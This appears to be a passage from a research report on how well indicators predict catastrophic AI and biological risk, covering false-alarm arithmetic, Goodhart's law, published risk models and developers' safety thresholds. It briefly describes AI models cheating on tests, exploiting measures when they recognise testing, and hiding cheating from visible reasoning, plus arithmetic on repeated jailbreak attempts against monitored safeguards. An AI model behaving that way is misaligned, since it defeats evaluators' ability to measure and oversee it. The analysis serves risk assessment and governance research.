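Financial crises are a favourable case for testing warning indicators because they are frequent, economists broadly agree on what counts as one, and governments have published monthly data for decades. If warnings based on these data still miss most of the danger periods, an untested threshold for AI or biology deserves little trust as a predictor, however sensible it looks.

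### Why most alarms would be false

The rarer an event, the less an alarm means. The noise-to-signal ratio gives the exact relation:

odds of a crisis after a signal = odds before the signal / noise-to-signal ratio

Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. In figures from Goldstein and colleagues, stock prices had a ratio of 0.46 for both currency and banking crises, but a signal meant a 48% chance of a currency crisis and only a 23% chance of a banking crisis. The indicator was equally good in both cases, but banking crises were less than half as common.

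Now take a much better indicator of a much rarer event. Suppose an alarm sounds in 90% of the years that precede a catastrophe and in 10% of the others, and that the hazard rate is 0.5% a year. Over 10,000 such years, the results would on average be:

| | Catastrophe follows | No catastrophe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 45 | 995 | 1,040 |
| No alarm | 5 | 8,955 | 8,960 |
| Total | 50 | 9,950 | 10,000 |

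Only 45 of the 1,040 alarms are true, or about 4%. If the hazard rate were 0.2%, fewer than 2% would be.

An alarm with a 4% chance of being true can still be worth acting on, because it raises the estimated risk of catastrophe almost ninefold, from 0.5% to 4.3%. After an alarm, a precaution that halves the risk for that year is worth up to about 2.2% of the cost of the catastrophe, compared with 0.25% before. A government might reasonably fund extra inspections or impose a short delay on a product in response. Closing an industry because of the same alarm would be much harder to justify, and people would probably start ignoring the alarms after the fifth or sixth false one.

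If the hazard rate is 0.5%, an alarm that is right at least half the time can sound in no more than about 0.45% of quiet years, or one in 220. Nobody could show that an indicator is that good by waiting, because the 3/n rule would require about 660 quiet years without a false alarm.

Combining indicators helps if their errors are unrelated. If a second indicator, as good as the first and independent of it, also gives a warning, the chance of a catastrophe rises from 4% to about 29%. The chance stays at 4% if the second indicator only repeats the first. METR's time horizons and the Epoch Capabilities Index are closer to repeating each other, because they draw on the same models and would both rise if developers trained those models to do well on tests.

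### Construct validity

When no outcome is available, researchers can still ask whether a measure captures what it is supposed to represent. Psychologists face this problem with intelligence and anxiety, which nobody can observe directly. They call such a quantity a construct, and a measure has construct validity if it reflects the construct and not something else.

*Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) treats catastrophic AI risk as a construct of this kind. The essay examines the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023 and since replaced. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels according to their capabilities and test results, and each level called for stricter precautions than the one below. Kasirzadeh reads the levels as a measurement of risk on a ranked scale and asks whether they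 reflect the actual danger (validity) and whether different evaluators would put the same model at the same level (reliability).

The policy counted an event as catastrophic if a model directly caused something like thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Kasirzadeh objects that this definition leaves out attacks that combine several models, each safe enough alone, and disasters that AI could contribute to indirectly, for example by intensifying an arms race. The policy also did not clearly justify its numbers, which would make it easier for a company to argue for a higher threshold and so for a lower safety level.

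Part of this criticism is too demanding. Any single scale will omit some routes to disaster, and a measure of what one model can do is useful even if other measures have to cover combinations of models. The objection about reliability is harder to answer, because an unreliable measure cannot be valid. If two runs of the same test correlate at 0.5, the correlation between one run and anything else cannot exceed the square root of 0.5, or about 0.71. The three time horizons that METR calculated for GPT-5.6 Sol came from the same attempts at the same tasks, yet they ranged from 11 hours to more than 270, so there is little point in asking what the horizon predicts.

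Expert forecasts have similar problems. Sarma and colleagues at RAND describe a large survey of AI researchers in which the median date for machines outperforming humans at every task was 2047, while the median for full automation of labour was 2116. Full automation also requires businesses to adopt the machines, which explains some of the 69-year gap. But the survey's medians a year earlier were 2060 and 2164, which are 13 and 48 years later, and rewording a question without changing the definition can move answers by 10 to 15 years.

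A test score can be repeatable and still measure the wrong thing. Sarma and colleagues cite an experiment on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects. Researchers hid one of the answer options and asked GPT-4 to supply it. GPT-4 was right 57% of the time, which is hard to explain unless it had seen some of the questions in training, in which case its score partly measures memory.

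Researchers can also check an indicator by comparing it with other measures. Scores on a test of dangerous biological knowledge should correlate more closely with scores on other tests of that knowledge than with scores on tests of law or history. If all the scores rise together, as they may when a better general model comes out, the biology test adds little information to an index of general capability.

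### Intermediate outcomes and later data

Catastrophes are too rare to test forecasts against, so forecasts have to be tested on the more common, smaller events that would come first. Sarma and colleagues recommend tournaments in which people forecast AI milestones 6 to 24 months ahead, so that their accuracy can be scored. They cite a tournament that a US intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2015, which showed that scoring forecasts over time can identify people and methods that do much better than the baseline.

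About 100 forecasts can be enough to show that a forecaster's probabilities are too low, and a few years of milestones could supply that many. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance to each of 30 separate events, and six of them happen, twice as many as expected. Someone whose 10% estimates were accurate would see six or more about 7% of the time, so the result is suggestive but not conclusive. If 20 out of 100 events happened, the forecasts would clearly be too low, because accurate estimates would lead to 20 or more only about 0.2% of the time.

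The questions need to be independent, which is difficult in AI because one surprise about the pace of the field can make many forecasts wrong at once. A set of 100 questions may therefore provide much less evidence than 100 independent questions would. From 2021 to 2023, the researcher Jacob Steinhardt compared forecasts of AI test scores with the results. Sarma and colleagues report that AI experts and superforecasters (people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments) both underestimated progress on tests such as MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. In the second year, machine-learning researchers' forecasts became better calibrated, while the superforecasters' forecasts were still too low.

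That result also matters for surveys of catastrophic risk, since superforecasters are often among the respondents. It doesn't show that their estimates of the danger are too low, because skill at predicting next year's test score may not carry over to judging a disaster decades away. Even a perfect record of predicting milestones would not validate the inference from capability to harm.

Work on currency crises suggests how to put an indicator through the same kind of test. Researchers would fix the indicator, its threshold and the event it is meant to predict, publish all three, and then wait. They would also have to keep the figures as first published. Berg and Pattillo found that one crisis model gave noticeably different results when they reran it on revised economic data for the same countries and years. AI data are also revised. METR's correction of March 2026 lowered some time horizons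 by up to 20%, so anyone who tests the old warnings with the new figures is using numbers that nobody had when the warnings were made.

Almost no one has run such a test for AI. Time horizons rose before the break-ins of 2026, but no one had said beforehand at what horizon to expect one. The laboratory trial of 2025 came closer, since experts and forecasters recorded their predictions, and the predictions for both groups turned out to be too high.

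### Goodhart's law

An indicator that passes every test can stop working once people act on it. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical relations tend to break down when governments use them for control. The common version of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. In 2018, David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four ways this can happen, which need different remedies.

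In the simplest case, a proxy misleads by chance alone. Suppose a developer has ten equally dangerous versions of a model, and a test of dangerous skill has random errors with a standard deviation of 5 points. If the developer releases the version with the lowest score, that score will on average be about 7.7 points below the true level, even without any cheating. Retesting the chosen version would remove this bias.

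A proxy can also track risk over its usual range and fail outside it. If regulators rewarded DNA suppliers for flagging more orders, protection might improve at first, but at some point reviewers would have so many matches that they would start to miss the dangerous ones. Past data would not show this, because no supplier has flagged that many orders before.

A different mistake is to treat a symptom instead of its cause, as doctors did with the heart drugs. The extra heartbeats were a sign of a damaged heart, and suppressing them did not repair the damage. AI developers could make a similar mistake by training a model until its visible reasoning no longer mentioned cheating or being tested. The model might still tend to cheat, and testers would have lost one way to detect it.

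Finally, someone with different aims can exploit the measure. Sarma and colleagues report that Meta submitted a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model to LM Arena, a public ranking of chatbots. Meta had tuned this version for conversational style, and it differed substantially from the released model. They also report that OpenAI funded the development of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. The mathematicians who wrote the problems learned of this only on the day OpenAI announced a model's results on them. This access doesn't prove that OpenAI trained on the problems, but it gave outsiders less reason to trust the score. An AI model may also exploit the measure itself if it recognises that it is being tested.

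Warnings can also change the events they predict. Berg and Pattillo note that a government may respond to a danger sign and avoid the crisis, or that investors may respond by pulling their money out and cause one. If ten alarms are correct and governments prevent six of the crises, the record will show four hits and six false alarms, and the indicator will look less accurate because governments acted on it. Sarma and colleagues give Moore's law as an example of a forecast that helped to make itself true. It began as an observation about the growth of computing power, and chip companies then adopted it as a schedule because they feared falling behind.

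Testers can prevent some gaming by keeping questions private and replacing them often. The IFP similarly suggests keeping the names of screened DNA suppliers from would-be attackers. But outsiders cannot check a secret test, which makes independent validation harder.

### Where AI forecasting stands

Sarma and colleagues reviewed methods for predicting artificial general intelligence, which they define mainly as AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as humans. They conclude that the field lacks the basic means to check how reliable its forecasts are. None of the forecast arrival dates has been reached yet. An older analysis of 95 predictions about AI could not distinguish expert predictions from non-expert ones, or from earlier predictions that had already failed.

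Few people build the models behind influential forecasts, and outsiders have not systematically tried to reproduce them. Some of the inputs, such as how much computation the human brain performs, are uncertain by orders of magnitude. Sarma and colleagues want independent teams to rebuild these models, vary the assumptions and look for cases where the predictions fail, as climate scientists do with theirs.

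The review also rates how robust the signals are. Trends in compute, capital investment and the general shift of forecasts towards earlier dates rate high, scaling laws rate medium, and specific arrival dates and forecasts of economic impact rate low. These ratings reflect how consistent and independent the signals are, not whether they have predicted anything correctly. A signal can therefore rate high and still be a poor predictor, as a count of extra heartbeats would have been.

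The high rating for the shift in forecasts is the most doubtful. Sarma and colleagues argue that the shift is stronger evidence because surveys, prediction markets and compute models all moved in the same direction. But they also warn that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, which can lead them to make the same errors. If the three methods are responding to the same news, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent methods would be.

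Even a perfect forecast of when AI will match human workers would not show how likely AI is to do great harm. Forecasters can be asked how much that danger would change if an indicator moved, which links the indicator to the harm, but their answers are just as hard to check.

### The indicators compared

The table applies the tests to the main candidate indicators for AI and biology. None has been validated against a catastrophe, so the third column gives the nearest outcome anyone has compared with each indicator.

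| Indicator | Does it measure the intended quantity? | Nearest check against an outcome | Likely failure as a target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Measures resources well, capability less well | Predicts loss when methods stay the same, but GPT-5 did not fit the ranking by compute | Developers get more capability from post-training or distillation |
| Time horizons and capability indices | Cover skill on tasks that software can score; METR's horizons are unreliable above 16 hours | Rose before the 2026 break-ins, but no one had set a threshold | Training on similar tasks, or models that cheat |
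| Biology test scores | Measure knowledge more than practical skill | The 2025 laboratory trial found no significant gain on its core tasks | Training that hides knowledge without removing it |
| Uplift in laboratory trials | Measures practical help, but so far only for beginners | Serves as an outcome for test scores; no check against real misuse | Choosing participants or tasks that make uplift look small |
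| Price of synthetic DNA | Measures the cost of one input | Fell at least 300-fold with no known attack | Little reason for anyone to manipulate it |
| Coverage and detection in DNA screening | Direct measures of protection, but coverage is a rough estimate | Test orders can measure detection; outside tests found weak screening at some companies | Suppliers screen every order but review matches carelessly |
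| AI incidents and near misses | Measure failures that someone found and reported | An April breach preceded the July break-in; nuclear precursors have a much longer record | Companies look less hard or report less |
| Expert forecasts of danger | Measure opinion, and depend on wording | Forecasters underestimated AI test scores in 2021–2023 | Forecasts influence funding and policy, which change the outcome |

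## How are measures of danger and protection combined into an estimate of risk?

Analysts estimate how many people will attempt an attack, how likely an attempt is to succeed, how often safeguards will fail to stop it and how much harm would follow, then multiply these estimates. They can use the result to work out how strong a safeguard needs to be and which unknown matters most. The result is much less reliable as an estimate of the risk itself, because experts have to guess the most uncertain inputs, and their guesses can differ more than a hundredfold.

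### Pairing danger with protection

In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) adapt methods from aviation and nuclear power. Their process starts with a risk tolerance, a level of risk that a developer commits not to exceed. One example is a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. They would prefer regulators to set the tolerance, as the US aviation authority does for aircraft.

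The developer then chooses two kinds of indicator. A key risk indicator is a measurable sign of danger with a stated threshold, such as a model's score on a hazardous task. A key control indicator is a measurable sign of how well a safeguard works. If the model crosses the danger threshold, the safeguard must reach a matching level on the control indicator. In a fictional example from Campos and colleagues, a model that scores 60% on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, needs a specified level of protection against theft to keep the yearly chance of more than $500 million in damage below 1%.

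Any two of the three quantities (tolerance, danger and protection) determine the third. If people attempt N attacks a year, each would succeed with probability s if the safeguards failed, and the safeguards fail with probability f, then a tolerance of T successful attacks a year requires

f ≤ T / (N × s)

The table uses invented figures for two attempts a year and a tolerance of one successful attack per century (T = 0.01).

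| Score on a hacking test | Chance that an attempt succeeds if safeguards fail | Highest acceptable failure rate for safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.5% | 100% (no safeguard needed) |
| 40% | 5% | 10% |
| 60% | 20% | 2.5% |
| 80% | 50% | 1% |

Estimating risk from test scores is hard because nobody knows how a score translates into successful attacks. Campos and colleagues suggest designing the test around that question. For instance, experts could decide which task an AI system would have to complete before it raised a criminal group's chance of getting malicious software into a large company by 10 percentage points. Passing the test would then correspond to an agreed increase in risk.

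A developer that cannot reach the required level of protection would have to stop development until it could. The tolerance covers all of a company's risks together, so a company that allots half of it to hacking risks has to halve the acceptable failure rates in the table. Companies also have to share the tolerance with each other. If ten developers each allowed themselves a separate 1% chance of disaster a year, the combined chance would be almost 10%.

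### A worked example

This example uses the second row of the table, where safeguards currently fail 20% of the time, and includes the damage from each successful attack. The ranges below are also invented, and each should contain the true value 90% of the time.

| Input | Best estimate | 90% range | Share of the total uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts a year | 2 | 0.2–20 | 55% |
| Chance of success if safeguards fail | 5% | 1.7–15% | 13% |
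| Chance that safeguards fail | 20% | 10–40% | 5% |
| Damage per successful attack | $500 million | $100 million–$2.5 billion | 27% |

The best estimates multiply to 0.02 successful attacks a year, or $10 million in damage a year. Multiplying the four high ends together would exaggerate the uncertainty, because all four inputs are unlikely to be at their worst at once. If the inputs are independent and their logarithms follow bell curves, the squares of the logarithmic ranges add up. The inputs are uncertain by factors of 10, 3, 2 and 5, whose base-10 logarithms are 1, 0.48, 0.30 and 0.70, so the result is uncertain by a factor of

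10^√(1² + 0.48² + 0.30² + 0.70²) ≈ 22

The 90% range for yearly damage therefore runs from about $450,000 to $220 million. More than half of that uncertainty comes from the number of attempts. If intelligence agencies could count attempts exactly, the uncertainty factor would fall from 22 to 8. Knowing the safeguards' failure rate exactly would reduce it only to 20. But the safeguards are the input a developer controls, and halving their failure rate halves the risk whatever the other values are.

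The average over the whole range is about $59 million a year, nearly six times the best estimate, because a few very bad possibilities raise it. A tolerance for expected damage therefore depends heavily on how analysts treat the worst cases.

Uncertainty also means that safeguards need a large margin. According to the formula, safeguards that fail 10% of the time would keep this pathway at one successful attack per century. Because the formula uses best estimates, there is an even chance that the true rate is higher. To be 95% sure of meeting the tolerance, the developer would need safeguards that fail only about 0.7% of the time.

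### Published risk models

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) applies this approach to the risk that one person or a very small group starts an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. It compares the present with a scenario in which AI helps people plan an attack and raises by 10 percentage points the share of science and engineering graduates who can make a virus as complex as influenza in a laboratory. The table gives the main inputs, with an arrow where AI changes them.

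| | Laboratory biologists with PhDs | Science and engineering graduates | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Able to make a virus in a laboratory | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Able to carry out the rest of the plan | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Would try in a given year, per million | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Attacks a year (the product) | 0.006 → 0.012 | 0.0016 → 0.034 | 0.0005 → 0.010 |

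(Righetti's tables label the third row as the share of people who would be stopped, but the calculation works only if it is the share who would not be.)

The attacks add up to about 0.008 a year now and 0.057 with AI. Righetti gives each attack a 20% chance of growing into an epidemic, which makes the yearly risk about 0.16% now and 1.1% with AI. Righetti's simulations, which draw each input from a range, produce nearly the same estimates, with medians of 0.15% and 1.05%. The 90% intervals overlap, at 0.02–1.4% now and 0.15–13% with AI.

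In the table, biologists with PhDs account for about three-quarters of the risk now, but graduates account for 60% of it in the AI scenario. Part of the increase in risk comes from assuming that graduates and others would be twice as willing to try if they knew AI could help. Without that assumption, the risk with AI would be about 0.7% instead of 1.1%.

Righetti attributes most of the uncertainty in the present-day estimate to how many trained biologists would want to cause an epidemic and how deadly the worst epidemics would be, neither of which AI capability tests measure. The inputs also reinforce each other. The expected toll would stay below 10,000 deaths a year if the only change were that a tenth of graduates could make a virus, and below 33,000 if the only change were that one graduate in a million wanted to try each year. With both changes, it would exceed 100,000.

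Six subject experts and five superforecasters reviewed the risk model and gave their own figures. The median expert put the yearly risk at 0.2% now and 0.6% with AI, close to Righetti's estimates. The reviewers had read Righetti's draft before they answered, which makes this agreement weaker evidence. Some reviewers' ranges for the same input did not overlap.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine models of cyberattack risk, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker in a year, the chance of success and the resulting damage. The researchers estimated these four quantities first for attackers without AI, then for attackers using AI systems that could complete particular tasks on two hacking tests, Cybench and BountyBench.

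Nine cybersecurity experts gave estimates for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies, in two rounds with a discussion in between. They disagreed much less about probabilities than about quantities such as the number of attackers, and their disagreement about quantities grew as the AI system's tasks got harder. This may be partly because a probability cannot exceed 100%, while the number of attackers has no upper limit. One expert's figure for an AI-assisted attack was a third of the figure without AI, apparently because the expert overlooked the starting value.

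Murray and colleagues also used language models to simulate experts, to cover all nine scenarios cheaply. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average, but their quantities were up to 70% lower. When the researchers multiplied the probabilities and quantities together, the human estimates of the increase in risk could be more than ten times as high as the simulated ones.

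The AI systems of late 2025 raised the estimated risk in seven of the nine scenarios. The estimate fell for state espionage and for ransomware attacks on large companies. The simulated experts thought current AI tools might mislead skilled attackers, but they also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the original estimates. This cut off the worst cases and lowered the average, so some of the apparent fall is a side effect of the method. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions and publish them so that experts can find out where they disagree.

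A risk model can also omit the pathway that leads to disaster. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) divides possible catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have only imagined and those that nobody has imagined. Ordinary risk analysis covers the first group and part of the second. The paper proposes that one team write detailed scenarios while insurance analysts independently estimate the likelihood and cost of each. American insurers already do part of this for terrorism. The government has asked them to estimate their losses from a hypothetical car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium across Atlanta.

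More scenarios would make the list of pathways more complete, and keeping the two teams separate should stop writers from inflating the odds of their own scenarios. But the insurers in the Atlanta exercise only had to estimate losses from an event they were told to assume. For AI, they would also have to estimate the probability of the event, with no record of past claims.

### What can be measured on the protection side

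In these calculations, safeguards on AI models, monitoring of their users, and screening of DNA orders lower the chance that an attempted attack succeeds. Disease surveillance and vaccines reduce the harm from an attack that does succeed.

Campos and colleagues suggest control indicators for AI developers. Security levels can describe how hard a model would be for different kinds of thief to steal. To measure protection against misuse, a developer can count the jailbreaks (inputs that make a model ignore its safeguards) found in tests or per month of real use. For models capable of doing great harm, Campos and colleagues want positive evidence of safety, such as the share of a model's internal components that researchers can reverse-engineer and explain. In early 2025, no method could give strong assurance of that kind for language models.

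A jailbreak rate should be read together with monitoring figures. If a safeguard blocks 99% of harmful requests, someone who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. If the developer also notices 5% of the blocked requests and bans the person responsible, the chance of success before a ban is about 17%, however long the person keeps trying. But if this monitoring covers 80% of users, the average chance rises to 33%, because the rest can keep trying until they succeed. A developer would therefore have to report the share of requests its safeguards block, the share of blocked requests it notices and the share of users it monitors.

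For disease surveillance, the main measure is the time between the first infection and the first alert. If infections double every five days, an alert two weeks earlier comes when the outbreak is about a seventh of the size. Alerts are rare, so coverage is easier to track. Harvard's Belfer Center recommends upgrading the monitoring of wastewater and airborne particles across the United States, including in rural areas. The share of the population living in monitored areas would be a simple indicator of progress.

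The time to a vaccine runs from the publication of a pathogen's genome to the first authorised dose. For COVID-19 this was almost 11 months, from January to December 2020. This excludes the time needed to make and deliver enough doses for everyone. Vaccines for other diseases may also take longer, because scientists had already worked on vaccines against related coronaviruses before COVID-19 appeared.

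Researchers measure protection less often than danger, partly because it is harder to test. Testing a model's capabilities requires the model and a set of tasks. Testing its safeguards also requires skilled people who try to defeat them, and the result can become outdated as soon as someone finds a new method. Realistic tests of outbreak response are even rarer because they require an outbreak or a large exercise. Developers can advertise a model by publishing high capability scores, but publishing measurements of protection may help attackers find the weakest target.

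Responsibility for protection is also divided. An AI company can test its own model, but protection against a pandemic depends on hospitals, water utilities, vaccine makers and governments, and none of them is responsible for the overall level of protection. Campos and colleagues add that developers have few safeguards to choose from against the most serious risks. Developers tend to treat protection as fixed and monitor capability instead. The cyber risk models are similarly limited, because their estimates of rising losses hold only if defenders do not improve.

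### Forecasts that depend on a condition

No data link test scores to deaths, so analysts ask experts to estimate the link using conditional forecasts. In a conditional forecast, a person estimates the probability of one event assuming that another has happened.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* summarises a 2025 study, the largest of its kind on biological risk from large language models (LLMs). Its panel had 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. About three-quarters of the experts had doctorates, and 27 had experience in both biosecurity and laboratory biology. The panel estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then estimated it again for 13 scenarios in which AI had reached a particular capability by early 2026, and for several safeguards.

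| Assumption | Median expert's estimate of the risk in 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards on AI models and compulsory DNA screening | 0.4% |

The last row assumes that developers keep their most advanced models private and protect them against jailbreaks, and that major economies require suppliers to screen customers and orders. By the experts' estimates, these measures would remove almost 90% of the added risk. Those estimates are opinions that assume the safeguards work as intended, and no one has tested the measures together.

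Most participants did not expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey. The Forecasting Research Institute thinks AI has probably also passed another of the 13 milestones, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats.

If the experts' numbers were right, the estimate for 2028 should have risen to about 1.5% once o3's result was known, but it does not seem to have. Later in 2025 the institute surveyed 77 forecasters about the laboratory trial of AI and novices. Their median estimate for a slightly broader event, an outbreak with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage, was still 0.3%. The two panels differed, so this does not prove that anyone changed their mind. But people may react less to a test result than they said they would, perhaps because they have seen the test's weaknesses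 by the time the result arrives.

The experts' median estimate of risk was also a quarter of a percentage point higher given a high score on a written test than given evidence that half of non-experts can make a virus. This order is odd, because making a virus is much closer to an attack. The difference could easily be noise, but it suggests that the panel did not distinguish well between knowledge and practical ability.

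### Ranking indicators by information

Forecasters can use conditional forecasts to calculate a likelihood ratio, which measures how much an indicator should change an estimate of risk. The ratio is the probability of seeing a signal if a catastrophe is coming, divided by the probability of seeing it if none is. It is the inverse of the noise-to-signal ratio. Multiplying the odds of a catastrophe before the signal by the likelihood ratio gives the odds after it.

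A 1% risk means odds of 1 to 99. A signal with a likelihood ratio of 3 raises those odds to 3 to 99, which is a probability of 3/102, or about 2.9%. At low probabilities, a signal therefore multiplies the estimated risk by roughly its likelihood ratio.

The same arithmetic can be used in reverse to find the likelihood ratio forecasters have in mind. If they say how far a finding would move their estimate, the ratio is their new odds divided by their old odds. The table shows these ratios for the 2025 expert study and for the Forecasting Research Institute's surveys about the laboratory trial, in which about 5% of the novices with AI completed the core tasks.

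| Finding | Change in median risk for 2028 | Implied likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|
| AI matches top virologists on the written test | 0.3% → 1.5% | 5.1 |
| Half of participants succeed in a repeat of the trial, instead of 5% | 0.3% → 1.3% | 4.4 |
| A quarter of participants with AI succeed in a repeat, against 5% without it | 0.3% → 0.7% | 2.3 |
| The actual result of the 2025 trial | 0.3% → 0.2% | 0.7 |

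The last row shows an update that forecasters actually made. Of the 65 who answered again after seeing the trial's result, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The spread of estimates also narrowed. In the first survey, the middle half of the estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range.

An indicator with a high likelihood ratio can still be of little use if its signal almost never appears. The next table compares two hypothetical indicators of an event with a 1% yearly risk. Indicator A gives an alarm in 20% of the years before a catastrophe and 2% of other years. Indicator B gives one in 90% of the years before a catastrophe and 30% of other years. The last column shows the average share of the uncertainty about the event that each indicator removes, a standard measure from information theory.

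| | Likelihood ratio of an alarm | Risk after an alarm | Risk after no alarm | Uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indicator A | 10 | 9.2% | 0.8% | 5% |
| Indicator B | 3 | 2.9% | 0.1% | 14% |

Indicator B is more informative overall, although an alarm from it raises the estimated risk less than an alarm from indicator A does. When B gives no alarm, the estimate falls to about a seventh of its starting value, whereas the absence of an alarm from A barely changes it.

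This changes the ranking of the biological indicators. The written virology test had the highest implied likelihood ratio, but AI models have already passed the milestone, so forecasters would learn little from another high score. The result of the next laboratory trial is still uncertain. Forecasters expected 7% of participants with AI to succeed in a 2026 repeat and 11% in a 2030 repeat, so a result of 25% would surprise them and 5% would be mildly reassuring. A new trial would therefore be more informative than another round of written tests if the forecasters are roughly right about how laboratory skill relates to danger, which cannot be checked against any record of past epidemics.

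### Developers' thresholds

AI companies publish safety frameworks that set out what they will do when their models become more dangerous. Most of these frameworks use capability thresholds, which pair an ability with the safeguards it requires. A risk threshold would instead limit the probability and severity of harm.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. All twelve scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, often because they used words such as "severe" without saying how to measure severity. Several companies judge risk relative to what competitors have released, so standards could decline across the industry without any company breaking its own rules. Some had weakened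 earlier commitments without clearly explaining why.

The criteria come from Campos and colleagues' framework, and both papers come largely from the nonprofit SaferAI, so the scores partly measure agreement with SaferAI's own approach. The scores also cover what companies have written down, which may differ from what the companies do. But a company that adopted its rivals' best practice on every criterion would score 54%, so impossible standards cannot fully explain the low scores.

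In 2026, developers began to reach some of their highest thresholds. In February, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as "High" risk for hacking as a precaution, according to the model's system card. In August, Reuters reported that OpenAI could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the next level, "Critical", and had paused internal work on it that did not meet stronger controls. OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating in September, in *Path to Astra*. It began to release the model two days later, but restricted access to its full hacking abilities to a small group of testers. This is close to the if-then rule that Campos and colleagues describe, although OpenAI set the thresholds and judged whether its own safeguards were sufficient.

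Anthropic, however, dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards, Semafor reported in February 2026. Under the new policy, it would not pause if it had no significant lead over a competitor. Deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold also takes judgement. In its June system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic acknowledges that the model without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but concludes that it had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons.

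### Should thresholds limit capability or risk?

Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, asked 166 experts in late 2024 how far they agreed with 98 statements, on a scale from −2 to 2. Respondents agreed most strongly that outsiders should be able to verify thresholds (1.56) and that conflicts of interest can influence how people set them (1.54). They firmly disagreed that companies alone should set thresholds (−1.43), and widely agreed that training compute alone should not determine whether a risk is unacceptable.

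Respondents were less united on whether capability thresholds should be derived from risk thresholds, so that an ability counts as too dangerous when it implies an unacceptable level of risk. Those outside the private sector leaned towards this idea (an average of 0.70), while those in the private sector were almost neutral (−0.08). Only about a fifth of respondents worked in the private sector, so their average is based on a few dozen people at most.

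Murray and colleagues argue that capability thresholds alone are inadequate. A company that never estimates risk cannot know how much a safeguard reduces it or whether the reduction is enough. Testing each ability separately also misses dangers that come from combining abilities. For example, a model might be only moderately good at writing malware and at deceiving employees, but good enough at both to complete an attack.

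The main objection to risk thresholds is that nobody can estimate the risk well enough. One participant in a public consultation that Schuett and colleagues ran alongside the survey said "no one knows or can agree on how to determine the probability". Righetti's estimate of the annual probability of an AI-assisted epidemic has a 90% interval of 0.15% to 13%. If the legal limit were 1%, one company could use a figure from the low end to defend releasing a model, while another that used the high end would have to withhold the same model.

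A threshold for the result of a laboratory trial would leave less room for argument. But justifying a limit of 11% of graduates, rather than 5% or 30%, requires some estimate of the harm that would follow. Koessler and colleagues, who want companies to rely mainly on capability thresholds, would still use risk estimates to help set them. This approach is better while the estimates remain so wide, because a regulator would need them only when setting or revising a threshold, and outside experts could challenge them before any company's release depended on them.

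## What do output, productivity and investment figures reveal about the danger?

If AI took over most human work, GDP and productivity would probably grow much faster, but the growth might come too late to warn of a catastrophe. Two economies with the same GDP can face very different dangers, depending on how much they spend on protection. AI revenue and investment change earlier, but they measure the demand for AI, which is only loosely related to the danger.

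### The case for watching GDP

GDP is the market value of everything an economy produces for final use in a year. Statistical offices in nearly every country calculate it by similar rules, partly from company accounts and tax records. Many of their figures go back decades. An AI developer cannot choose how GDP is calculated or withhold the figures, as it can with many measures of its own models.

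Standard growth models also predict that advanced AI would have a large effect on GDP. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviews models in which machines replace workers and can then build more machines, which typically speeds up growth. Growth accelerates further if AI can also do research. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) suggests that a fully automated economy might grow by 20–30% a year, in line with the historical growth of computing hardware. At 25% a year, output would double in about three years, compared with 23 years at 3%.

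The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano used doublings like these to define a slow takeoff, a relatively gradual transition to very powerful AI. In a slow takeoff, world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. Kokotajlo notes in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* that many people have adopted this definition. A four-year doubling requires growth of about 19% a year, so even in a slow takeoff the world economy would grow faster than it ever has on record.

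In 2021, the economist William Nordhaus proposed tests that could reveal such an acceleration earlier. If information technology were about to cause runaway growth, productivity (output per hour worked) should be growing faster, a rising share of income should be going to owners of capital instead of workers, and computers and software should make up a growing share of all capital. Nordhaus concluded that runaway growth was not near, but his data predate ChatGPT.

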